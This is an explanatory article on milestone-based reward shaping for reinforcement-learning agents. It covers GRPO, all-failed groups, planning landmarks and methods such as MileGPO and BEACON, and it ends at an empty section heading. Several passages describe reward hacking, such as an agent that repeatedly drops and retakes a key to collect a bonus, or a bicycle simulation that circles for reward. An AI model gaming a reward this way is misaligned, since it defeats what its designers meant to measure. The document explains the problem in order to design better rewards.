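# Milestone-based reward shaping: turning successful trajectories into intermediate rewards for reinforcement learning

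## Sparse rewards and the idea of paying for progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards that depend on the results of its actions. The agent tries actions without being shown the right ones, and a training algorithm makes the actions that preceded higher rewards more likely. This works well when rewards come soon and often. When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that rarely finishes has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

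Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Milestone-based reward shaping takes these extra rewards from past successes. A person or a program picks out intermediate steps shared by the runs that finished the task, then rewards later runs for reaching them. Each of these steps, called a milestone, is an event or state that a program can check for and that the designer treats as a sign of progress.

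Most of the recent work concerns language-model agents, which browse the web, operate phones or repair software over many turns. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized model took an average of 83.7 turns per attempt at a software task. At the end of each attempt, the agent receives a single reward, 1 if its work passes the check and 0 if it doesn't.

### The basic vocabulary

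*Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) sets out the usual mathematical model. A state is the agent's situation. An action the agent takes in that state leads, sometimes with an element of chance, to a new state and a reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and the conversation so far is treated as the state. A trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

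A small task makes this concrete. An agent has to get out of a building with a locked door.

- In an ordinary successful run the agent takes a key at step 2, opens the door at step 5 and reaches the exit at step 8. Reaching the exit pays 1. Nothing else pays anything.
- The agent can drop the key and pick it up again, as often as it likes.
- There is also a window. An agent that climbs through it reaches the exit at step 4 without touching key or door.

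The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Here γ = 0.95, so the run through the door has a return of 0.95⁷, about 0.70, and the run through the window has a return of 0.95³, about 0.86. The window is therefore the better way out under the task's own rewards, and the best policy uses it even if no agent has found it yet.

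The reward at the exit is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final result. A process reward scores individual steps, usually using a learned model or a language model acting as judge. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between them. Outcome rewards track real success closely but don't distinguish near misses from other failures. Process rewards give feedback at every step, but the quality of that feedback depends on the scoring model, which may reward steps that can be executed but don't advance the task.

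Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a run deserve credit or blame for its total reward. Laud considers it perhaps the hardest part of reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent takes the key, opens the door, and then wanders about until time runs out. Its total reward is 0, so it can't tell from the reward that the first two decisions were better than the wandering.

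Extra rewards could separate them, but they also risk reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the reward while failing at what the designer meant it to measure. If the designer gives a reward of 0.2 every time the agent picks up the key, an agent that keeps dropping it and picking it up will collect far more reward than one that leaves the building.

### Learning from a group of attempts

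Much current training of language-model agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The algorithm samples several attempts at the same task from the current policy and scores each one. An attempt's group-relative advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves considerable memory and computation. But if every attempt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing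 to the update.

With a plain outcome reward, every action in a run gets the same advantage. If the wandering run from above is in a group where another attempt reached the exit, its advantage is negative, so training makes taking the key less likely, along with the wandering. In the successful run, the same action gets a positive advantage. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often such contradictions occurred while training a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At the peak, more than 40% of actions received advantages of opposite sign in different runs, although the agent had taken them in identical states. GRPO's success rate in that experiment was 76.7% on the short tasks and 53.5% on the long ones.

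(GRPO in this plain form also ignores how long a run took. The door and the window both score 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the window unless the designer adds one, for instance by discounting.)

### How often a group gives no signal

Take a task with five stages in a row, and an agent that passes each stage half the time. It completes the task with probability (1/2)⁵, or once in 32 attempts. All eight attempts in a group fail with probability (31/32)⁸, which is about 78%. Nearly four groups in five therefore produce no learning at all. The figures get worse quickly as stages are added, and larger groups help less than one might hope:

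| Stages, each with a pass rate of one half | Success rate per attempt | Chance that all 8 fail | Chance that all 32 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 34% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 78% | 36% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99% | 97% |

*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If a task has H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability ε, and each group contains K attempts, then the expected number of groups until the first success is 1/(1 − (1 − ε^H)^K), which is at least ε^(−H)/K. With ε = 1/2 and groups of eight, that is about 4.5 groups for five steps and about 128 for ten. The formula assumes that the policy stays fixed until then, which is somewhat pessimistic, since an agent that trains on many tasks at once can improve on a hard one by learning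 from the easier ones.

Real training runs show the effect. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained on ALFWorld with groups of eight and reports that about 40% of the training batch had zero advantage, including groups in which every attempt succeeded. The algorithm averages over the whole batch, so if half the runs have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared training checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. But a worse model fails every attempt on more problems, so the correlation would appear even if all-fail groups did no harm to learning.

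One response is to sample more. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome reward alone is enough for long interactive tasks, and its training setup uses 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, or 2,880 runs per update. The table suggests that sampling more should work better on tasks with fewer stages. At five stages, going from 8 attempts to 32 cuts the all-fail rate from 78% to 36%, but at ten stages it barely changes the rate, because each further stage doubles the number of attempts the agent needs.

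Even when a group contains a success, what the agent learns from a hard task often depends on that single run, including whatever was clumsy or lucky about it. In the five-stage task, roughly nine in ten of the groups of eight with any signal have exactly one success, compared with about six in ten for groups of 32. *Explore More, Drift Less* shows that a lone success among n attempts gets an advantage of √(n − 1), while each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of eight, these are about 2.65 and −0.38.

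### What the failed runs contain

The all-fail groups still contain information. In the five-stage task, about 47% of all attempts pass at least one stage and then fail. Wang and colleagues observed a similar share, 39–47%, in ALFWorld. In more than 99% of the all-fail groups of eight, some attempts get further than others, so a reward of a fifth of a point per stage would make almost all of these groups usable for comparison.

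Hou and colleagues have some evidence that a failed run that got further is closer to success. When all attempts at a task failed, they had a much larger model pick a point in one of the failed runs and write a short continuation from there. The agent then took over and tried to finish. Training on the continuations that led to success raised the share of initially failed software tasks that the agent came to solve from 8.1% to 18.9%. It seems that in a fair number of failures, the agent could do the rest of the task once it was past one bad stretch. This doesn't establish that rewarding stages would have the same effect, since the larger model supplied the missing steps.

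Yang and colleagues favoured runs in which a larger share of the steps led to an observation new to that run, but only in groups where every run had failed. This improved on the standard methods in ALFWorld and in a simulated web shop. But when they restarted failed runs from their exact final states, the runs that had seen more did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. An agent can see much of the building and still be in the wrong room without the key. Novelty may help exploration, but it is a poor measure of how much of the task remains. Successful runs are an obvious place to look for a better measure.

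### Shaping before language models

Animal trainers faced the same problem first. A rat that has never pressed a lever cannot earn food by pressing it, and it may take a long time to press the lever by accident. According to Laud, the standard remedy is to feed the animal when it approaches the lever. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, dates the first shaping by hand to 1943, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. He traces the first printed use of the word to a 1951 article by Skinner. To make a dog raise its head, Skinner advised choosing a line on the wall, rewarding the dog whenever its head rose above it, and then choosing a higher line. The dog then no longer earns food for reaching the old height, whereas an agent given a fixed bonus for picking up the key would keep receiving it indefinitely. A year later, Skinner trained a Dalmatian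 to leap up a wall within twenty minutes. He had taped stripes to the wall to measure the dog's progress, and Peterson suspects from the photographs that the dog was partly jumping at the stripes.

Robotics researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, mention a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard, a group of robots that learned to forage, and a simulated bicycle, which became notorious for riding in circles to collect its bonus. The foraging robots are the closest precedent for milestone rewards. Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, gave them "progress estimators", functions that rewarded or penalised a robot according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. She expected these to speed up learning and to make it less likely that a robot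 would be rewarded for inappropriate behaviour that happened to reach the goal by chance.

The word "shaping" has since had two meanings in the field, as Konidaris and Barto (2005) point out in *Autonomous Shaping*. It can mean training on easier versions of a task first, or adding intermediate rewards to the task itself. Milestone rewards are the second kind. Konidaris and Barto also took a step towards getting those rewards from experience. Their agent solved small navigation puzzles, learned which sensor readings went with high reward, and used that knowledge to find the goal much faster in a larger puzzle. They were concerned that rewards written by hand take labour and may change which behaviour is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that doesn't change which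 behaviour is optimal.

### Three design choices

The designer of a milestone reward has to decide where the milestones come from, how to detect that a run has reached one, and how much reward to give for reaching it.

Milestones come from successful runs, which are hard to get when the agent rarely or never succeeds. These runs may be rare successes from earlier in training, or an expert may supply them. Zheng and colleagues give a language model one of the agent's own successful runs, ask it for a list of checkpoints, and have it revise the list when a better run turns up. The choice of runs matters a great deal, because if every successful run so far used a key to open a door, the key and the door will look essential even though the agent could succeed without them.

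Detecting a checkpoint is easy in the key-and-door task, where a program can check whether the door is open, but harder on a phone screen. Zheng and colleagues compare a description of the agent's action with the wording of the next checkpoint on the list, and count the checkpoint as reached if the two are similar enough in meaning. Such a detector can miss a checkpoint the agent has reached or count one it hasn't, and the agent will train on these mistakes.

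The designer can reward a milestone once or every time the agent reaches it, can reward only the step that reached it or all the steps that led up to it, and can treat failed runs differently from successful ones. The size of the reward also matters, because a large enough bonus for the key and the door will make the eight-step route worth more to the agent than the window.

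## What a milestone is, and when reaching one is progress

Whether to reward an agent for taking the key depends on how taking it relates to getting out of the building. In most successful runs the agent uses the key, but an agent can also leave by the window, or take the key and never find the door.

A milestone consists of a description, such as "the agent takes the key", and a yes-or-no check that a program can apply to any run. Wang, Yan and colleagues, who call their training method BEACON, write the check as a function Φ(s, a, s′) that equals 1 if taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ completes the milestone, and 0 otherwise. In ALFWorld, their program searches the simulation's text replies for signs that the agent has, for example, picked up or heated an object. Someone who knows the environment has to write these checks, which Wang, Yan and colleagues list as a limitation.

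The check determines whether the event happened. The designer infers that the event is progress because it occurred in successful runs, and that inference can be wrong.

### Neighbouring ideas

A subgoal set by hand can use the same kind of check as a milestone taken from successful runs, but a designer chooses it. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, one task has hand-written milestones for switching on a phone's cellular service, looking up a contact and sending a message. A designer can include a step that no agent has ever managed, which is impossible with milestones taken from successful runs, but can also overlook the window.

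*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines bottleneck states as small regions that an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the environment, and gives a doorway and a key as examples. Bottlenecks depend on the environment's layout and not on the reward, so an agent can often reuse them for other tasks. For the same reason, reaching a bottleneck isn't always progress on the current task. If the task is to leave a building, the only door to the cellar is a bottleneck, but going through it doesn't help.

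A demonstration waypoint is a point on one particular route, such as the floor tile where the expert stood at step 3. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a milestone as a stage that any successful attempt must eventually reach, whatever clicks lead to it. The paper tests web agents by changing the user's request partway through, and it uses these milestones so that the change arrives at the same stage of the task whichever route the agent took. One example is having completed the first search for daytime flights and seen the results. The search can count even if it finds no flights.

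A process reward model gives each step a score, whereas a milestone is either reached or not. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this difference in presenting MiRA, a Google DeepMind method that uses subgoals written by a language model rather than the "noisy, unverifiable scalars" of process reward models. A large language model also decides whether the agent has completed each subgoal, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Still, whether a subgoal is complete is a narrower question than how good a step is, and a person can check the answer more easily.

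A value estimate is the estimated chance that the agent will succeed from its current state if it keeps acting as it does now, so it changes as the agent learns. Early in training, an agent with the key might get out once in twenty attempts, and later nineteen times in twenty, while the milestone "has the key" stays the same. A milestone can therefore be necessary for success even if an agent that reaches it is still unlikely to succeed. Yang and colleagues make this point about their novelty measure, which they say certifies "necessity, not proximity". The agent has to see some minimum number of different things in every successful run, so a run below the minimum has certainly failed, but the measure doesn't rank failed runs by how close they came to success.

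### Necessary, sufficient or merely associated

A milestone is necessary if every successful run reaches it, and sufficient if reaching it ensures success. It is merely associated with success if it is neither necessary nor sufficient, but runs that reach it succeed more often than average.

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at the key-and-door task and gets out in 20 of them, 18 times through the door and twice through the window. It also has a habit of looking at a map on the wall at the start of every run. The counts, invented for illustration, might be these:

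| Event | Successful runs with it (of 20) | Failed runs with it (of 80) | Success rate of runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the map | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Takes the key | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Opens the door | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Climbs through the window | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Climbing through the window is sufficient here but not necessary. Taking the key and opening the door are associated with success, but neither is necessary or sufficient. Looking at the map occurs in all 20 successes, as it would if it were necessary, but the agent can leave without looking at it. Successful trajectories therefore can't prove that an event is necessary, however many include it, although a single one without the event proves that it isn't.

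Proving that a milestone is necessary requires knowing how the environment works. Researchers in automated planning, where a program has a full list of the available actions and their effects, call a necessary milestone a landmark. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point during every plan that solves the task. It also proves that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

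Another test needs less computation and never accepts a false landmark, though it can miss real ones. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a program that deletes every action that could make the fact true, then tries to solve a simplified version of the task in which actions never undo anything. If even the simplified task can't be solved, the fact is a landmark. In the building, deleting "take the key" leaves the window, so the key isn't a landmark. If someone bricks up the window, the key becomes one. With the window open, the landmark is "takes the key or climbs through the window", which planners call a disjunctive landmark. *Revisiting Landmarks* (Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt, 2025) gives the example of a delivery truck that has to pass through one of two cells but can choose which.

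Even a proven landmark may be useless as a reward. Hoffmann and colleagues note that everything true at the start of the task is trivially a landmark. All attempts in a group share the same start, so rewarding it would add the same amount to every score and leave the group-relative advantages unchanged. Other landmarks are side effects. If opening the only door always rings a bell, every successful run rings the bell, but no later step depends on it. *The LAMA Planner* credits Zhu and Givan with the narrower idea of a causal landmark, a fact that is a precondition for some action in every plan. In a building without a window, the key would be a causal landmark but the bell would not.

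### Steps undone, and steps in either order

Suppose the agent takes the key, drops it in the corridor and arrives at the locked door. A check for the event "takes the key" still counts the milestone as reached, while a check for the state "holds the key" does not. The state check is better here, because the agent can't open the door without the key. Once the door is open, however, the agent no longer needs the key, and if it drops the key, the state check would wrongly record a loss of progress.

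*The LAMA Planner* has a rule that handles both cases. A landmark stays accepted once the agent has reached it. It is required again if it is now false and either belongs to the goal or must be true immediately before some landmark that the agent hasn't reached yet. The planner estimates the remaining distance as the number of landmarks not yet reached plus the number required again. With the window bricked up, the landmarks are the key, the open door and the exit, so the count starts at 3. It falls to 2 when the agent takes the key and returns to 3 if the agent drops it before opening the door. If the agent drops the key after opening the door, the count stays at 1.

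Repetition causes a related problem. Hanou and colleagues point out that a truck can pick up a package it has just delivered, drive away, and deliver it again. Their landmarks depend on how many packages remain undelivered, so delivering the same package again doesn't count as progress.

If the door also has a bolt, the agent can slide it back before or after taking the key. A list of milestones has to put one of these first, so any detector that follows the list will misjudge some good runs. In *AndroidLens* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, a language model judges ordered milestones one at a time and starts looking for each at the step after the previous one was completed. If the list puts the key first, but the agent slid back the bolt at step 1 and took the key at step 2, the judge would start looking for the bolt at step 3 and might never find it. *AndroidLens* therefore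 gives the judge all the milestones of an unordered group at once. *ToolSandbox* arranges its milestones in a graph instead of a list. The agent may look up the contact before or after switching on the cellular service, but must send the message after both.

Planners also distinguish between weaker and stronger orders. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) calls an order natural if the first fact is always true at some time before the second, and necessary if it is always true at the step immediately before. Without the window, the order between holding the key and opening the door is necessary, but the order between holding the key and reaching the exit is only natural. There is no order between the key and the bolt.

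### Selection on success

A sample of only successful runs can't show whether an event made success more likely, a problem called selection on success. In the table, all 20 successful runs include the map and only 18 include the key, so someone who studied only those runs would rank the map above the key. But all 80 failed runs also include the map, so looking at it doesn't distinguish success from failure, whereas the key is far more common among the successes.

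In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model extracts lessons from past runs. When it has both successes and failures, the model is instructed to find the earliest decision at which they diverged. When it has only successes, it is instructed to look for non-obvious choices they all share, including actions that a naive agent "might skip or do differently". In effect, the model has to replace the missing failures with its own predictions of what a naive agent would do. That may work for household chores, where its predictions are good, but I expect it to work less well on unfamiliar software.

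Including failed runs doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the designer pools 50 runs from early in training, of which 5 succeeded, with 50 from late in training, of which 25 succeeded. If the agent picked up the map habit between the two batches, runs with the map succeed 50% of the time and runs without it 10%, even if the map contributes nothing. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MileGPO* that association with the final reward can't separate real progress from incidental correlation, and they also compare different actions the agent took from the same state. The most direct test, where the environment allows it, is to cover the map and see whether the agent still gets out.

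Successful runs also contain only the routes the agent already takes. If 5% of its successes go through the window, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 sampled successes will use it. If the agent never tries the window, collecting more runs won't reveal that route.

### How well subgoals predict success: the MiRA test

Wang, Gooding and colleagues checked their subgoals against the outcomes of a set of web-navigation runs. They first treated completing every subgoal as a prediction that the run would succeed.

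The precision was 0.79, so about 79% of the runs that completed every subgoal succeeded. The other 21% completed the whole list and still failed, which means that the list as a whole was not sufficient. The recall was 0.60: of the runs that succeeded, only about 60% had completed every subgoal. In the other 40%, the agent finished the task with at least one subgoal unmarked. (The unrounded figures, 0.7917 and 0.6032, are what one would get from 38 successes among 48 runs with a full list, and 63 successes in all. Multiples of these counts would fit equally well.)

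The researchers attribute the low recall to the agent sometimes finding a valid route around a subgoal, as our agent does when it uses the window. Some of the gap could also come from the language model that checks the subgoals, if it missed some that the agent had completed. Recall can be as low as 0.60 even when each subgoal is missing from far fewer than 40% of successes. If five subgoals each appeared in 90% of successes, independently of the others, only 59% of successes would contain all five. Requiring every milestone on a list can therefore exclude many successes, even if each milestone is reasonable on its own.

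They then used the share of subgoals completed as a score, which worked better. The AUROC was 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.46, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Tau is lower than the AUROC partly because success is binary. Two successful runs tie on outcome even if one completed more subgoals, and such ties keep tau below 1. The chance of success also rose with every additional subgoal completed.

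These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The runs came from an agent trained with MiRA, so it had already learned to follow subgoals of this kind. An agent trained on outcomes alone might skip more of them. The researchers also used this validation process to choose the examples and instructions for the model that writes the subgoals. Still, the result supports using such subgoals to compare runs, and is a good reason not to require any single one.

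*DynSTEER* (2026) compared automatically generated milestone graphs with expert ones on *ToolSandbox* tasks and found a precision of 84.0% and a recall of 81.9% for the tool operations they contained. These numbers are higher than MiRA's, but they measure agreement with experts, which is a different test. If the experts forgot about the window, a program that also omitted it would still score perfectly.

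### Whether it matters how the agent got there

Paying for a milestone is simplest if all runs that reach it are in the same position afterwards. Wang, Yan and colleagues build BEACON on this assumption, which they call the milestone Markov property:

P(what follows | milestone state, everything before) ≈ P(what follows | milestone state).

BEACON argues that once an agent has reached a milestone, its future depends little on how it got there. For example, after the agent has picked up an object, success depends on what it does next and not on how it found the object. This lets BEACON compare runs that reached the same milestone and judge the actions leading up to it separately from anything that went wrong later.

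The strength of the assumption depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the whole conversation so far, the assumption is trivially true, because the state already includes everything that came before. The assumption is substantive when the state is something that different runs can share, such as "the door is open".

The assumption can fail when the agent has a limited number of steps. Suppose it has ten steps and needs three to get from the open door to the exit. If it opens the door at step 5, it can reach the exit at step 8, but if it opens the door at step 9, it has reached the same milestone too late to succeed. Adding the number of remaining steps to the state would fix this case. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that time constraints and inventory limits weaken the assumption, and their ALFWorld runs stop after 30 steps.

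Training without the part of BEACON that compares the final outcomes of whole runs reduced success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 23.4%, far below the 72.8% of plain GRPO. In the web shop, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%. The BEACON paper attributes the ALFWorld drop to the agent learning actions that reached milestones but led to failure later. The experiment doesn't test the Markov assumption on its own, because removing the comparison also removed the reward for finishing the task.

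## Milestones from the states that successful runs share

The simplest way to find milestones is to count how many successful and failed runs pass through each state, then keep the states that occur often in successful runs and rarely in failed ones. McGovern and Barto (2001) proposed an early version in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*. MileGPO, by Qian and colleagues, applies the same idea to language-model agents and adds several corrections, which matter more than the counting.

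### Diverse density and the two rooms

A standard test for such methods has two rooms joined by a doorway, with the agent starting in one room and the goal in the other. There are many ways across a room, so successful runs differ in most of the floor tiles they cross, but they all pass through the doorway. Runs that time out in the first room never reach the doorway.

Diverse density turns this pattern into a score. In the form that Klissarov and colleagues give, the score of a state s is

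DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ) over successful runs τ × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ)) over failed runs τ,

where P(s ∈ τ) is the number of times s occurs in run τ, divided by the length of the run. The program scores every state, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a separate sub-policy to reach each one. An agent that has learned to reach the doorway can use the skill again when someone moves the goal to another corner of the second room.

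The score is crude because it can depend much more on how long successful runs stay in a state than on whether failed runs visit it. Suppose there are four successes of 10 steps each and four failures of 20 steps each. A state that also occurs once in every failure loses only 19% of its score, because each failure multiplies the score by 0.95. But if the agent spends two steps in a state in every success instead of one, the state's score is 16 times higher. If P is instead set to 1 when the state occurs in a run and 0 when it doesn't, a single failed run that crosses the doorway reduces the doorway's score to zero, and so does a single success that avoids it. The goal scores well under either definition of P, so the designer has to exclude it by hand.

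Klissarov and colleagues also point out that the agent must solve the task several times before the search for subgoals can begin. They describe a variant by Stolle and Precup that looks for states the agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. This variant doesn't sort runs into successes and failures.

Other methods look for bottlenecks in a graph that has a node for each state and an edge for each possible move. Q-Cut finds the set of edges with the lowest total transition probability whose removal would separate the start from the goal. In the key-and-door task, if the two routes share no step, that set must include an edge on the route through the door and another on the route through the window. Q-Cut would therefore find both ways out if the agent had tried both. Betweenness instead measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states.

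In *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) argue that such graphs take time to build and become inaccurate when the environment is random. Their agent learns from both single tiles and blocks of nine tiles, and acts on whichever leaves it less uncertain. Near a doorway, the best move differs between tiles in the same block, so the agent switches to single tiles. In a two-room test, these switches had marked the doorway by the fortieth episode.

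### Merging a group of runs

It is impossible to draw the full graph of everything a language-model agent might see, but GRPO already samples several attempts at the same task, and these attempts pass through some of the same states. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) merges the attempts into one graph. Identical states become a single node, and each action becomes an edge to the state it led to.

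Their method, GraphGPO, measures the shortest distance from each state to success along these edges, even if the path combines steps from different runs. It then compares actions taken from the same state by how close to success they brought the agent. This way, a step can earn credit for making progress in a failed run or lose credit for being a detour in a successful one. Early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not. Building the graph and computing the credit took about 0.13 seconds per iteration, compared with 217 seconds for running the attempts.

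However, Qian and colleagues found that credit based on distance to the goal was equal for 54.4% of the pairs of actions from the same state in ALFWorld and for 72.7% in WebShop, a simulated online store. Two states equally far from the goal can also have very different chances of success. MileGPO therefore keeps the distance credit and adds credit for milestones, which it finds in the same graph.

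### How MileGPO scores a state

MileGPO scores each state that a successful run visited, apart from the final one, on three quantities:

- The excess success rate is the success rate of the runs that visited the state minus the success rate of the whole group, or zero if the difference is negative.
- Coverage is the share of successful runs that visited the state.
- Connectivity is the number of edges into and out of the state, relative to the best-connected state on any successful run.

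The score is the excess success rate plus coverage plus a quarter of the connectivity.

Take eight runs of the key-and-door task, four of them successful. All eight begin with a look at the map on the wall. All four successful runs then take the key. Three of them go on to open the door, and the fourth, key in hand, climbs through the window. One failed run takes the key and wanders off, two go down to the cellar, and one roams the corridors. Without connectivity, the scores are:

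| State | Successes (of 4) | Failures (of 4) | Excess success rate | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 4 | 1 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Door open | 3 | 0 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| At the map | 4 | 4 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Through the window | 1 | 0 | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The map outranks the window, although looking at the map makes no difference and the window is the fastest way out. Coverage is responsible, because it depends only on the successes and so brings back selection on success. Leaving it out would have a cost too, since a state that one lucky run happened to visit would then outrank the key. (The all-or-nothing form of diverse density would be no use here. It gives all four states a score of zero, since the key and the map occur in failures and the door and the window are each missing from a success.)

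The balance between the two terms also changes as the agent improves. When seven of eight runs succeed, no state can have an excess success rate above 0.125, so the ranking depends almost entirely on coverage. When only one run succeeds, every state in that run has full coverage, so the ranking depends on which of those states the failed runs also visited. When no run succeeds, there are no milestones, so MileGPO provides little benefit.

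Failed runs are used to identify "traps", which are states that no successful run visited and that either appeared in at least two failed runs or were visited more than once by a single run. A trap's score is its excess failure rate plus a smaller term for repeated visits. In the example, every run that entered the cellar failed, compared with half of all runs, so the cellar has a trap score of 0.5, or more if the agent kept going back. When every run in a group fails, the excess failure rate is zero for every state, so only states the agent keeps returning to can count as traps.

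### Reliability weights and sibling actions

MileGPO also gives every state a potential, a number that measures how near the state is to a good milestone. Each milestone contributes its weight multiplied by 0.2 once for each step needed to reach it, and the potential is the largest of these contributions. A move earns extra credit if it raises this potential and loses credit if it raises the matching potential for traps. MileGPO does not penalize a move for leading away from a milestone.

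Suppose the agent is in a corridor, one step from the key and one step from the map. In the simplest version of the method, every milestone has a weight of 1. The corridor has a potential of 0.2, and the key and the map each have a potential of 1, so going back to the map raises the potential by 0.8, as much as taking the key does. Reliability weighting divides each milestone's score by the highest score in the group. The key keeps its weight of 1 and the map's weight drops to 0.77, so going back to the map raises the potential by only 0.57.

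That is still a large reward for a second look at a map, so MileGPO's last stage examines the moves that led into each milestone. It measures a move's local progress as the sum of the number of steps by which the move shortened the distance to the goal and the new state's success rate relative to the group. It then subtracts a penalty if runs that made the move failed more often than runs that made other moves from the same state.

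Then it compares sibling actions, which are different actions the agent took from the same state. In the example, 80% of the runs that went from the map to the key succeeded, and none of the runs that went elsewhere did, so the key gets a margin of 0.8. The map gets no margin because every run went there first, so it has no sibling. The comparison resembles a small experiment because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, so runs that leave the same state by different actions should otherwise be alike. Qian and colleagues don't present it as an estimate of cause and effect, and an estimate from eight runs would be very imprecise.

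MileGPO scales both results so that the largest in the group is 1, adds them to 1, and multiplies the milestone's score by the sum. Suppose the agent takes the key at step 2, and then either climbs through the window at step 3 and reaches the exit at step 4, or opens the door at step 5 and reaches the exit at step 8. The new scores are 3.47 for the key, 2.50 for the door, 1.88 for the window and 1.67 for the map.

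The window now ranks slightly above the map. The map still scores high because every observed route to the exit passes through it, so reaching it shortens the distance by a step. No run in the group shows that the agent could have skipped it. The map would be kept even under the strict setting that Qian and colleagues used for ALFWorld, which drops every milestone without positive local progress. In WebShop they only halved the score of weakly supported milestones, and they counted high coverage or a good sibling margin as enough support.

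### Results on household tasks and shopping

Qian and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on each environment for 300 updates, with eight runs at each of 16 tasks per update. They retrained GraphGPO and an earlier method, GiGPO, the same way. GiGPO also compares actions from the same state, but judges each one by the final result of its own run. They also trained MileGPO once without the local checks and once without the local checks or the reliability weights, to measure what the milestone stages contribute. The table gives success rates on WebShop and on 134 ALFWorld tasks of a kind not used in training.

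| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, retrained | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO, retrained | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestone discovery alone | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Discovery with reliability weights | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Discovery alone, which finds states that successful runs share and rewards them equally, did worse than GraphGPO on both ALFWorld and WebShop, even though it added these milestone rewards to all of GraphGPO's distance credit. On ALFWorld, the method stayed slightly below GraphGPO with reliability weights and surpassed it only when local checks were added. On WebShop, the weights brought most of the gain.

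The differences are small, and each method was trained only once. The three random seeds behind each figure varied only the testing, so they don't show how much the results would change with retraining. On ALFWorld, MileGPO's lead over GraphGPO is about four tasks out of 134. On WebShop, MileGPO's 78.6% beats the retrained version of GraphGPO but only matches the 78.7% that Cheng and colleagues had published for GraphGPO. On ALFWorld tasks like those in training, discovery alone, GraphGPO and the full method scored within about a point of each other.

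Qian and colleagues also examined 569 pairs of sibling actions from GraphGPO's WebShop runs. Each pair had one action from a successful run and one from a failed run, and both had received equal credit based on distance. Equal-weight milestones ranked the successful run's action higher in 17.0% of the pairs, and reliability weights did so in 26.5%. With either weighting, most pairs remained tied or were ranked the wrong way.

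Even a correct ranking by this measure may reward the wrong thing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to buy a green shirt in a youth fit for under $40. The successful run searched for a price below $40, and the failed run searched for $40 to $50. The reliability weights favour the first search, but both searches found the same shirt, at $16.99. The failed run chose the colour and size but bought the shirt without choosing the youth fit, which seems the likelier reason for its failure. The successful run chose the youth fit in one of its 28 steps, most of which changed nothing on the page.

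### Do milestones add anything to the graph?

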